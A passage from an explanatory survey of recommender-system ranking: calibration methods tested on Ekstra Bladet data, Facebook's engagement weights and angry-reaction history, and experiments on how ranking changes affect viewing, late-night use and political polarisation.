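$$\tilde p_\lambda(i\mid u) = p(i\mid u) + \lambda\,\big[\tilde p(i\mid u) - p(i\mid u)\big]$$

At λ = 0.5, the sports fan ends up halfway between the old and new shares, at 0.4875, 0.175 and 0.3375.

### The test on Ekstra Bladet's articles

Kruse and colleagues tested NAILS offline on logs from the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet. *EB-NeRD* (Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues, 2024) introduced this data set, which covers more than a million users and 125,000 articles. To measure the mix of content, the researchers produced 200,000 lists of ten articles, drawing each list from 155 candidates.

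The researchers tried two targets. The editorial target was the mix of categories among the candidate articles. Editors had selected these articles, so the researchers treat the mix as an approximation of what the editors intended. The approximation is rough, since a newsroom may publish many crime stories because they are quick to write. The uniform target gave every category the same share.

The table shows the divergence from each target, with every method at its best setting of λ. The "pooled" columns show the divergence for all users' recommendations combined, and the "per user" columns show the average divergence of individual users' lists.

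| Method | Editorial, pooled | Editorial, per user | Uniform, pooled | Uniform, per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | 0.277 | 3.802 | 1.450 | 4.872 |
| NAILS, ten most probable articles | 0.054 | 3.422 | 0.066 | 3.160 |
| NAILS, articles drawn at random by probability | 0.003 | 2.025 | 0.014 | 2.508 |
| CaliRec | 0.241 | 0.496 | 0.010 | 0.028 |

CaliRec minimises this divergence list by list, so it predictably brought individual lists much closer to both targets. But under the editorial target, its lists taken together were hardly closer to the target than the original ranking was. Rounding may explain this. In a list of ten, a category with a 3 per cent share gets either no place or at least 10 per cent of the places, and if the algorithm rounds the same way for everyone, the errors add up. With NAILS, individual lists remain far from the target, but their deviations largely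 cancel out when the lists are combined.

The better method therefore depends on whether the newsroom wants every reader to get the mix or only the site as a whole. A site could meet a target of half sport and half politics by showing only sport to half its readers and only politics to the rest. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in targets for the exposure of sellers or creators (*Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment*). An overall target can appear to be met while some groups, or some members within a group, get very little exposure, so their method has separate terms for the balance between groups and within them.

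The approximation in NAILS caused little error here. The pooled divergence, measured on the predicted probabilities of all the candidates, was only 0.0002 for the editorial target and 0.0003 for the uniform one. Most of the remaining gap came from showing only the ten most probable articles, which crowds out lesser interests, as in Steck's example.

Coverage, the share of candidate articles that appeared in at least one list, was 88.4 per cent in the original ranking. Under the editorial target, it rose to 92.3 per cent with the ten-most-probable version of NAILS and fell to 85.2 per cent with CaliRec. Under the uniform target, coverage with the same version of NAILS was 85.8 per cent at its best setting and 73.5 per cent at almost full strength. Under this target, a small category has to fill as many places as a large one, so it repeats the same few articles. Drawing articles at random gave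 full coverage even without any correction.

The researchers measured ranking accuracy separately, on 13.3 million logged page views. Accuracy here is the chance that the model ranks an article the reader clicked above one the reader did not. It rose under the editorial target with both methods, slightly more with NAILS, and generally fell under the uniform target. Moving toward a chosen mix therefore does not always reduce accuracy. The gain may have occurred only because the original model overrepresented some categories and the editors' mix was closer to what readers clicked.

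Kruse and colleagues describe the impact on user engagement as minimal, but their test used clicks from pages that Ekstra Bladet had already shown. No reader saw a list produced by NAILS, so the test cannot show whether people would read the extra political articles or leave the site.

### Pushing everyone away from popular items

The same shift can suit some users and not others. In *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, Schirmer, Thielmann and colleagues (2026) tested this with popularity instead of topics. They fed a recommender artificial histories of either very popular or obscure items and recorded the difference in its average internal activity. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it makes a prediction pushes the recommendations toward obscure items, and subtracting it pushes them toward popular ones. Their method, SPREE, estimates how far the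 popularity of each user's recommendations is from that of the items in the user's history, and sets the direction and strength of the push accordingly.

For comparison, they also pushed all users' recommendations equally toward less popular items. The table shows the mismatch between recommendations and users' histories, where 0 is a perfect match. Each method ran at the greatest strength that reduced ranking accuracy by no more than 10 per cent.

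| Data | No push | SPREE | Same push for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foursquare visits in Tokyo | 0.210 | 0.200 | 0.509 |
| MovieLens, 1 million ratings | 0.211 | 0.176 | 0.434 |
| MovieLens, 20 million ratings | 0.418 | 0.382 | 0.378 |

The uniform push increased the mismatch by 143 per cent on the Foursquare data and by 106 per cent on the smaller MovieLens set, and it also worsened the fit on a set of beer ratings. It helped only on the larger MovieLens set, where it barely changed how popular the recommendations were.

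These tests were also offline, and they judged recommendations against users' past choices. An operator that wants people to discover obscure films is deliberately departing from those choices and may accept a worse match. But an operator that steers everyone away from popular items to correct a bias toward them should first check that the bias exists. On the Foursquare data, the original recommendations already matched users' histories well, and on the other three datasets the recommended items were mostly less popular than what people had chosen before.

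## Combining predictions into one score

NAILS and similar methods adjust a ranking that already exists. In most large feeds, that ranking comes from a value model, usually a weighted sum of predictions:

$$\text{score} = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_k p_k$$

Here *p* is the chance that the viewer will take an action, such as liking or sharing the post, and *w* is the number of points the operator gives for that action. Facebook (2021) published this formula for its News Feed, without the numbers, and said it had chosen a linear form "for simplicity and tractability". *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) quotes a similar formula from leaked TikTok documents, with terms for likes, comments, plays and expected play time. *UMRE* (2025) notes that most systems use fixed rules of this kind, though some multiply the predictions instead of adding them.

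On Pinterest, these ranking weights reflect "business need", according to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025). *ReAlign* (2026) describes such weights as encoding "product-level preferences".

### A like against a comment

Suppose a viewer has a 0.20 chance of liking post A, a photo of a friend's dog, and a 0.01 chance of commenting on it. For post B, about a disputed local tax, the chances are 0.05 for a like and 0.02 for a comment. A like is worth one point.

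| Points for a comment | Post A | Post B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | A |
| 15 | 0.35 | 0.35 | Tie |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.65 | B |

The predictions are the same in every row, so better predictions would not settle which post should come first. Only the ratio of the weights affects the order, because doubling the points for both actions would double every score.

The same weights can affect people differently. *Baseline and Incremental* (2026), a paper on Instagram's feed, points out that when a viewer likes posts out of habit, likes have extra influence over everything that viewer sees. If someone likes posts four times as readily, with chances of 0.80 and 0.20, the two posts tie when a comment is worth 60 points instead of 15, so the dog stays first even when a comment is worth 30. Facebook's engineers describe the reverse effect, that an action a person rarely takes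 has little influence on that person's feed, as an advantage.

### The same weights inside a label

An operator can also put the weights into the training label. Suppose the label for each showing is 1 for a like plus 30 for a comment. With the squared penalty, the best prediction is the average label, and the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages:

$$E\Big[\sum_k w_k Y_k \,\Big|\, x\Big] = \sum_k w_k\, E[Y_k \mid x] = \sum_k w_k\, p_k(x)$$

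*Y* is 1 if the viewer takes the action and 0 otherwise, and *x* is everything the model knows before the viewer sees the post. An ideally flexible model trained on this one label therefore gives each post the same score as a value model with separate predictions. If 100 people see post A, 20 like it and one comments, the labels add up to 50 and average 0.50, as in the table. This holds even if the people who comment also like the post. Walmart's search label contains a value model in this sense, because it counts an order as much as 100 clicks.

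The equivalence does not hold with the absolute penalty. Most viewers do nothing, so the best prediction would be 0 for both posts. A model with limited capacity may also rank posts differently under the two designs.

Moving the weights into the label makes them much harder for outsiders to inspect and test. With a separate value model, someone who has the ranking code can see how many likes a comment is worth. Twitter made this possible in 2023 by publishing its weights for ten behaviours. An outsider can also change a weight and sort the same posts again. If the weights are in the label, the ranking code contains a single prediction. A score of 0.50 could belong to post A or to a post that half its viewers like and nobody comments on. The weights appear only in the code that prepares the training data, and testing a different weight means training a new model.

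Someone who knew the scores and the action rates could calculate the weights, but users don't see the scores. In the example, 0.20*a* + 0.01*b* = 0.50 and 0.05*a* + 0.02*b* = 0.65, so *a* is 1 and *b* is 30.

Exchange rates can also arise without anyone writing them down. Lukasik, Menon and colleagues (2025), in *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels*, study models that learn to put posts with a positive label above posts without one. If engineers train a single ranker on likes and comments together by adding up the two objectives with weights *a*, the best possible score is

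$$\sum_k \frac{a_k}{\pi_k(1-\pi_k)}\; p_k(x)$$

where π is how common the action is overall. Suppose 10 per cent of showings lead to a like and 1 per cent to a comment. With equal weights on the objectives, a comment counts as much as 9.1 likes, and post A ranks first. If only 0.5 per cent lead to a comment, it counts as much as 18 likes, and post B ranks first. Lukasik and colleagues call the extreme case, in which one label decides the order, a "label dictatorship". They recommend combining the labels before training, which avoids this effect if the penalty for a wrongly ordered pair grows with the difference between its labels.

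### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

Facebook's weights are the best-documented example because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed internal documents in 2021. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that staff feared people might eventually leave. In January 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) announced that the News Feed would prioritize posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the change would improve well-being and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. The internal documents show that the company also wanted to reverse the 2017 decline.

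Staff had little more than a month to choose the weights, as Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also looked at experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after receiving more feedback. The final scale for the first half of 2018 was:

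| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment generally needed at least five words or similar units to count as significant. (Hagey and Horwitz give slightly different points for event replies.) Facebook could then multiply the total by a factor based on the relationship between the people involved, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

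When a comment is worth 30 points, the post about the tax outscores the post about the dog. Some of the evidence for that number was about how comments benefit the person who receives them, and whether that person then posts more. This evidence is useful to a company that wants more posts, but it does not show that a third person benefits from reading the argument. In a related criticism, Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the document does not mention asking users about the content of posts or comments.

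The change did much of what Facebook wanted. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had declined.

Publishers noticed what the points rewarded. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post, a list of things white people say. It had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all the comments were significant and none of the shares had added text, the shares and comments were worth 545,000 points before the relationship factors were applied, and 480,000 of these came from comments. BuzzFeed had lost traffic under the new system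 and had an interest in changing it, but in November a Facebook researcher found that posts with more negative comments got more clicks, both for BuzzFeed and across 13 other publishers and sites.

In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had increased the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 per cent. Politicians may like to blame an algorithm for their attacks on opponents, but the researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India.

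Staff proposed several remedies. One was to give less weight to "downstream" interactions, the shares and comments that the system predicted a post would receive as it passed along a chain of reshares. This reduced the spread of false content in early tests, and in spring 2020 Facebook made the change for civic and health topics. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, wanted to extend it to other topics. After meeting Zuckerberg, she told colleagues, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI stood for "meaningful social interactions", which Facebook had presented as a way to improve well-being. The company was now judging proposals to reduce harm by whether they lowered the number of these interactions.

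### The angry reaction

In 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions to the like button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that by 2017 each was worth five likes. Staff reasoned that a reaction took more effort than a like and showed that the post had made a stronger impression. The company also tended to give high weights to new features it wanted people to use. In public, it said that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

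Nieman Lab (2021) quotes an employee who asked on an internal board whether this would make the feed more controversial than agreeable. A colleague replied, "It's possible." In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on low-quality civic news, civic and health misinformation, toxic civic posts and anti-vaccine content. From then on, the extra exposure for such posts was a foreseen side effect of the weight. The weight also worked against users who clicked the angry face to express dislike, as Zuckerberg had once suggested, because their clicks led the system to show similar posts more often.

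In 2019, Facebook employees proposed giving different reactions different weights. The company rejected a worldwide change at the last minute. A staff member later explained that "the voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types". By keeping the weights equal, Facebook avoided ranking emotions publicly, but it was still judging anger to be worth as much as love and several times as much as a like.

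| Period | Like | Love | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After the 2018 cut | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| After the first 2020 cut | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From autumn 2020 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The last change followed research showing that users disliked receiving angry reactions to their posts. Staff had considered giving angry reactions either 0.5 points or zero, and asked the communications team which would be more "externally defendable".

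After Facebook cut the weight on angry reactions to zero, its data scientists reported that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Merrill and Oremus give no figures for these declines. At about the same time, Facebook also changed other weights and stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each. The change to the angry weight may therefore not explain the whole improvement.

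The documents also vary in reliability. A former member of Facebook's integrity staff says in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* that many are casual posts and comments by people who had no part in the decisions. So the employee's early question shows that someone saw the risk, but not that managers considered it. The casual sourcing matters less for the weights themselves, and a Facebook spokesperson confirmed in 2021 that the angry weight was still zero.

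Reactions were only one part of the score. Live video could get a weight of up to 600, which helped several low-quality videos spread extremely fast. The average post scored a few hundred points, but a few reached a billion. Facebook penalized some harmful posts by halving their scores, but a post with a billion points would still have stayed at the top of the feed.

### Did anger count for more than love?

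Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the headline "Five points for anger, one for a 'like'" is misleading, because love and the other new reactions had the same weight as anger. (It also says that Facebook cut only the angry weight in 2018, whereas Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook cut the weight of all five reactions to four points.) *If You Think Facebook Is Full of Dubious Outrage-Bait* (Wolfe, 2021) adds that people used love far more often than anger. A 2020 document records 63 billion likes, 11 billion love reactions and 429 million angry reactions a week. At five points each, love would have supplied 55 billion points and anger 2.1 billion.

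The objection is correct about Facebook's intentions, since the documents contain no evidence that the company singled out anger for promotion. It also helps explain why activity did not fall when Facebook set the angry weight to zero. Anger supplied less than 2 per cent of the points from these three reactions, so removing it would have barely changed where most posts ranked.

A feed ranks individual posts, and angry reactions are concentrated on certain ones. Suppose a false rumour has a 0.05 chance of an angry reaction and a 0.02 chance of a like, while a holiday photo has a 0.20 chance of a like. If a like is worth one point and an angry reaction five, the rumour scores 0.27 and ranks above the photo, which scores 0.20. The rumour still leads with anger at four points, and falls behind once anger is worth less than 3.6. A weight that has little effect on the total score across all posts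 can therefore have a large effect on posts where that reaction is common.

Wolfe also argues that anger can be a reasonable response to a video of police abuse. Some Facebook employees agreed, and one argued that posts that make people angry might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. Giving angry reactions a weight of zero doesn't hide such posts, but the reactions no longer raise their scores. The documents do not show how much exposure the posts lost.

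### Faithfulness, noise and gaming

Staff at most platforms still choose the weights, using live tests, surveys and their own judgement. Instagram automates part of this by searching for the weights that do best on a few main company metrics. *SaFRO* (2026), a method for short-video search, uses a model to set new weights for each user and query. As with LabelCraft, someone still has to choose the objective, and automatically tuning weights for a metric like Facebook's can produce the same problems faster.

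Milli, Pierson and Garg start from what the user would value on reflection. In their model, two producers compete for one user's attention, and one producer's item is better. The system's prediction for each behaviour combines the item's true value, the user's bias towards that behaviour on that item, random error and whatever the producer has done to manipulate it. They compare behaviours in three respects:

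- **Value-faithfulness:** how much more likely the user is to respond this way to the better item than to the worse one.
- **Noise:** how much the prediction varies with the data that happened to be available for training.
- **Strategy-robustness:** how costly it is for producers to increase the behaviour artificially.

For the user, the best weight on behaviour *j* is proportional to its value-faithfulness divided by the variance σ² of its prediction:

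$$w_j \propto \frac{\text{VF}_j}{\sigma_j^2}$$

Suppose the better item leads by 2 units on likes and 3 on comments, and the predictions have a variance of 1 for likes and 6 for comments. Comments are more faithful, but the best weights are 2 for likes and 0.5 for comments. These weights put the better item first 95 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for weights of 2 and 3, which ignore the noise. A low weight may therefore be best for a rare action, even if the action means a lot when it happens, because the system has few examples to learn from and its predictions are noisy.

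In this model, gaming does not change which weights are best for the user. Gaming is equally hard for both producers and they put in the same effort, so their efforts cancel out and the better item has the same chance as before. Only the producers lose, and weighting behaviours that are hard to manipulate would spare them some of the wasted effort. This result assumes that manipulation doesn't change an item's value. In Facebook's case, the Polish party said it had changed what it posted, and if harsher posts are worse for readers, gaming harms users too.

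Milli, Pierson and Garg tried their formula on about 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. Month by month through 2017, they ranked the pages with at least 100,000 views that month, using weights set from the previous month's data. They counted a love reaction as one unit of value and valued every other reaction at its correlation with love. They compared the resulting weights with weights that ignored noise and with Facebook's ratio of five to one.

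The top pages under the researchers' weights had more user value than those under either alternative. They also included less misinformation, according to Facebook's fact-checkers, and came from higher-quality sites, according to expert ratings. The first result is less persuasive than the other two because the researchers defined value through the same reactions they used to rank the pages, while the formula didn't include the misinformation or quality measures. The rankings were not personalized, and no users saw them.

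The weights favoured the love and wow reactions most. Facebook's researchers found that wow, like angry and haha, was more common on toxic posts and misinformation. A weight that works well on average could therefore still favour harmful posts on certain topics.

### One trusted signal

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, had already proposed a way to learn how each behaviour relates to value. They treat value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each recommendation and choose one behaviour, the anchor, whose meaning they are confident about. In a study of Twitter notifications, the anchor was pressing the "See less often" button. They assumed that users never do this for notifications they value.

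A simplified example shows how this helps. Suppose Twitter sends 1,000 notifications, users value half of them, and 50 lead to a press of the button. All 50 must come from the 500 unvalued notifications, so users press it on 10 per cent of those. Now suppose users reply to 100 notifications and press the button on one of these. If the 10 per cent rate also applies here, that one press stands for ten unvalued notifications:

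$$P(\text{valued} \mid \text{reply}) = 1 - \frac{P(\text{button} \mid \text{reply})}{P(\text{button} \mid \text{not valued})} = 1 - \frac{0.01}{0.10} = 0.90$$

In reality, the rate varies between users. People often open a notification to see what it is before they press the button. The researchers therefore used a Bayesian network, a diagram of which behaviours depend on which others, and fitted it to three days of data. The table shows the chance that a user values a notification after each behaviour, assuming the chance was 0.5 beforehand.

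| Behaviour | Ignoring that people open first | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking the notification in the app | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watching the video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Following a link | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replying | 0.570 | 0.932 |

Without the link between opening and pressing the button, watching a video seems like evidence that the user did not value the notification. The full model can also learn from combinations. Spending a long time in the app is strong evidence of value if the user opened the notification from the phone's home screen (0.906), but not if the user was already in the app (0.641). A value model with a single weight for time in the app could not represent this difference.

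The method replaces a list of weights with a smaller number of assumptions, some of them bold. The researchers estimated how behaviour depends on value by comparing notifications Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm chose. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the algorithm's. They describe this step as a heuristic that needs care.

They checked that the behaviours came out in a plausible order, but did not compare the results with users' own answers. They deliberately reported no engagement figures, since using a measure of value that differs from engagement may well lower engagement. They suggest checking the measure further by comparing it with surveys and watching whether more users complain or leave.

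The anchor needs particular scrutiny. The researchers rejected Twitter's "favourite" button as an anchor because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. "See less often" is clearer, but someone may write an angry reply to a tweet without ever pressing it. The model would then count that reply as strong evidence that the person valued the tweet.

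## What happens to users' choices

Live tests on Kuaishou and Amazon Music show that new labels, weights and target mixes change what people watch and listen to, but they rarely show how. A recommender can affect choices through which items it shows, the order it shows them in, and what it later learns from users' responses.

### Exposure, rank and retraining

People choose from what they see. Suppose one viewer in five finishes a certain documentary. If the app shows it to 200 people instead of 100, the number who finish it rises from 20 to 40, although nobody's taste has changed. People also pay more attention to items near the top of a list. A change in today's feed can also alter next month's feed through the feedback loop.

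*Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (Jesse and Jannach, 2020) treats exposure and rank as nudges, which steer people without forcing them. Leaving an item out is a "hiding" nudge, and placing it high or low is a "positioning" nudge. Retraining is harder to study because it involves the system's response as well as the user's.

| Effect | What a study must vary | What it must measure |
|---|---|---|
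| Exposure | Which items people see | How often they choose each item |
| Rank | The position of the same items | How often they choose each item |
| Retraining | Whether the system learns from the changed behaviour | Recommendations and choices after the original change has ended |

Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, isolated the effect of rank. They showed 585 people in the United States screenshots of Reddit's feed of popular posts, ten posts at a time. They rotated the order within each set so that each post appeared at different ranks. Participants had two minutes to pick one to three posts they would like to read. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place lowered its odds of being picked by about 40 per cent. If a quarter of people would pick a post at the top, about 17 per cent would pick it at those lower ranks.

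Participants rarely named a post's position as a reason for choosing it. Position also made no significant difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made they found the posts, so it seems to affect what people notice more than what they think of it. The test used still images and required everyone to pick something, whereas people scrolling through a real feed may never reach the sixth post.

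In a short-video app, a video's rank almost entirely determines its exposure. The app plays one full-screen video at a time, so users at least briefly consider every video it plays and never see those that rank too low.

### The sleep-reminder experiment

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports the results of a campaign that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran in spring 2022 to get people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, generally under 30 seconds long, telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep. The platform promoted the clips to a random tenth of its users and kept the rest as a control group.

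The platform changed one thing, the ranking score:

$$\text{score} = f(\text{user}, \text{video}, \text{context}) + b$$

The bonus *b* applied only to reminder clips for users in the treatment group between 1 and 5 a.m. The platform kept its size secret, even from the researchers. The bonus stopped as soon as a reminder had appeared in a user's feed, so each person got at most one boosted clip, while a typical user receives about 400 videos a day. The platform did not change any label, sample weight or weight in its value model, but its models kept learning from what users did.

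The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from each group, who had all used the app on the first day. The two samples closely matched in gender, type of location, phone price and app use in the week before. During the campaign, 18.5 per cent of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3 per cent of the control group, who could still get one through the ordinary ranking.

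Late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18 per cent higher. These averages include the large majority of the treatment group, who never received a reminder (a single short clip asking them to go to sleep). If the boost affected only the people who received a reminder because of it, their late-night use rose by about 93 per cent.

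The researchers followed both groups for eight more weeks. The table uses weekly totals, which give a slightly different figure for the campaign week.

| Week | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.82% | +2.07% |
| 1 week later | +6.93% | +0.86% |
| 4 weeks later | +4.95% | +0.94% |
| 6 weeks later | +4.80% | +0.85% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.60% | No significant effect |

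The lasting rise in late-night use is well established. Even in the eighth week, the estimate was almost four times its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate might vary by chance. The evidence for a lasting rise in total use is weaker. In weeks one to six, those estimates were 1.7 to 2.1 times their standard errors, and only three of the six were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

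### Why the reminders may have backfired

Luo and colleagues think that the campaign freed the recommender from a trap like the one in the example of the two lectures. In their model, the system underestimates some users' taste for celebrity content, shows them little of it and gets too little feedback to correct the mistake. The boost produces data that the system would not otherwise have had:

$$m_{\text{new}} = (1-\omega)\,m_0 + \omega\,\theta, \qquad \text{the feed changes only if } \omega\,|\theta - m_0| > \Delta$$

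Here *m*₀ is the system's old estimate of the user's taste, θ is the true taste, ω is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the information in the new data, and Δ is the smallest correction that justifies an update. Suppose the estimate is 0.2, the true taste is 0.6 and Δ is 0.1. Routine data with ω = 0.1 would move the estimate by only 0.04, which is less than Δ, so the feed would not change. Campaign data with ω = 0.5 would move it by 0.2, and the user would start seeing more celebrity content. Luo and colleagues call this "forced exploration".

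The researchers could not look inside the recommender, so they tested what should follow if the explanation were right. The effect should reach only people who could receive a reminder. Users who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign could not have received one, and among them the two groups spent the same amount of time in the app. Time spent on live broadcasts, which the boosted ranking didn't cover, did not change either. The effect also outlasted the boost, as expected.

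The mix of recommendations should change as well. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games, anime and sport took up a larger share of the treatment group's recommendations, while cars, books and farming took up a smaller share. Across 38 categories, the gains were larger for those that had often appeared alongside celebrity content in users' feeds before the campaign.

This pattern is some evidence against one rival explanation, that the reminders acted as advertisements for celebrities. Advertising should make people more willing to watch celebrity videos and similar content when the app recommends them. But the share of recommended videos that people watched rose in almost all categories, and the rise had no significant relation to celebrity content. Luo and colleagues infer that the system had become better at picking videos within each category. They acknowledge that the celebrities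 may instead have made people like the app more in general, although the figures for live broadcasts stayed flat, which is evidence against this.

Two results fit Luo and colleagues' explanation less well. Celebrity entertainment made up 2.03 per cent of recommendations, and its share rose by only about 0.01 percentage points in the following eight weeks, while the share of games rose by 0.15 points. If the system had just detected an unmet taste for celebrity content, it would presumably have recommended more of it. They also predicted the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, with increases of 1.13 and 1.71 per cent in the second and third of five groups and none in the most exposed group, but the differences are not statistically significant.

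They reject persuasion and novelty because those effects should fade soon after the reminders stop, and they reject habit because it should repeat people's earlier viewing instead of changing the mix. But habit could also change the mix. Someone who stayed up late during the campaign may have kept doing so, and the ranking score takes the time of day into account. More late-night sessions could bring more games and anime, even if the system had learned nothing new about the person's tastes.

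The reminders may have worked for a few people. Among users who had not opened the app late at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2 per cent lower in the treatment group, though the difference was only marginally significant.

A direct test would need a third group that receives the boosted reminders but whose responses the platform keeps out of its training data. If the effect disappeared in that group after the campaign, retraining would be the cause. Without such a group, the experiment shows that a tiny change in ranking raised late-night use for weeks, and retraining is a plausible reason. The true effect may be larger than the measured one because both groups shared the same models, so what the system learned from the treatment group could have changed the control group's feeds in the same direction.

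### Less hostile feeds

Outside researchers can compare a platform's feed with other possible feeds, even though they cannot retrain its models. Milli, Carroll and colleagues made this comparison for 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each person, they collected the first ten tweets in Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

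The table shows how the engagement-based tweets differed from the latest ones, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much individual answers vary.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

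People said they wanted the political tweets that Twitter's ranking chose less than those in a plain list of recent tweets. In Twitter's own tests, which Milli and colleagues cite, the same ranking made people spend more time on the site.

The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It was about as hostile towards the reader's opponents as Twitter's feed, and had about the same effect on how readers felt about them. Ranking by what people say they want may show them fewer attacks on their own side without reducing attacks on the other. The feed drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so a larger pool might have produced a better feed.

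Nobody used any of these feeds in daily life. The study changed no labels, weights or live rankings, and measured reactions to single tweets in a survey. It is good evidence of what Twitter's ranking selected, but not of how seeing such tweets for months affects people.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed people's real feeds. Affective polarisation is dislike of the opposing party, as distinct from disagreement with its policies. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that reordered X's main feed before it appeared. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the procedure in detail.

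A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. The extension left all feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down one group's feeds and added extra ones to another group's. Compared with its own control group, the first group saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts, and the second saw 23 per cent more.

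Afterwards, participants rated the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Ratings were 2.1 degrees higher in the group that saw fewer hostile posts (95 per cent confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1) and 2.5 degrees lower in the group that saw more (0.2 to 4.8). Both intervals come close to zero, but the effects point in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that shifts of this size match about three years of rising hostility in the United States. In short surveys inside the feed, participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more reported about 5 points more, but these differences were gone by the final survey.

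The extension used the language model's labels only to sort the posts. It changed the final order and, in the group that received extra posts, some of the content, but left X's own labels, weights and models unchanged. It had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. Participants' feeds had to contain at least 5 per cent political content, so people who see little politics would probably react less.

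### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five other ways of arranging feeds over a longer period, from September 2024 to February 2025. Three of them had won a competition among researchers. A browser extension applied them on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. The analysis covers 9,386 people, 2,729 of whom kept the platforms' own rankings.

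- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced them with posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
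- **Add News** inserted articles from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

The first two changed only the order of posts, while the others also changed which posts people saw. All five used labels from separate classifiers and did not change the platforms' own labels or training weights.

Taken together, the five rankers reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person with a changed feed would be less polarised than a random person with an unchanged feed about 50.8 per cent of the time. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other shrank by 1.5 degrees out of 100, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own party. All five estimates showed a reduction in polarisation, but only two were significant on their own: Add News (0.044 SD) and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic (0.042 SD).

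The five share one control group, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Polarisation was also one of ten main outcomes. If none of the ten had really changed and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40 per cent chance of at least one result below the 5 per cent threshold. But Stray and colleagues had planned the pooled analysis in advance, and the experiment on hostile posts found an effect in the same direction. The effect is therefore most likely real but very small.

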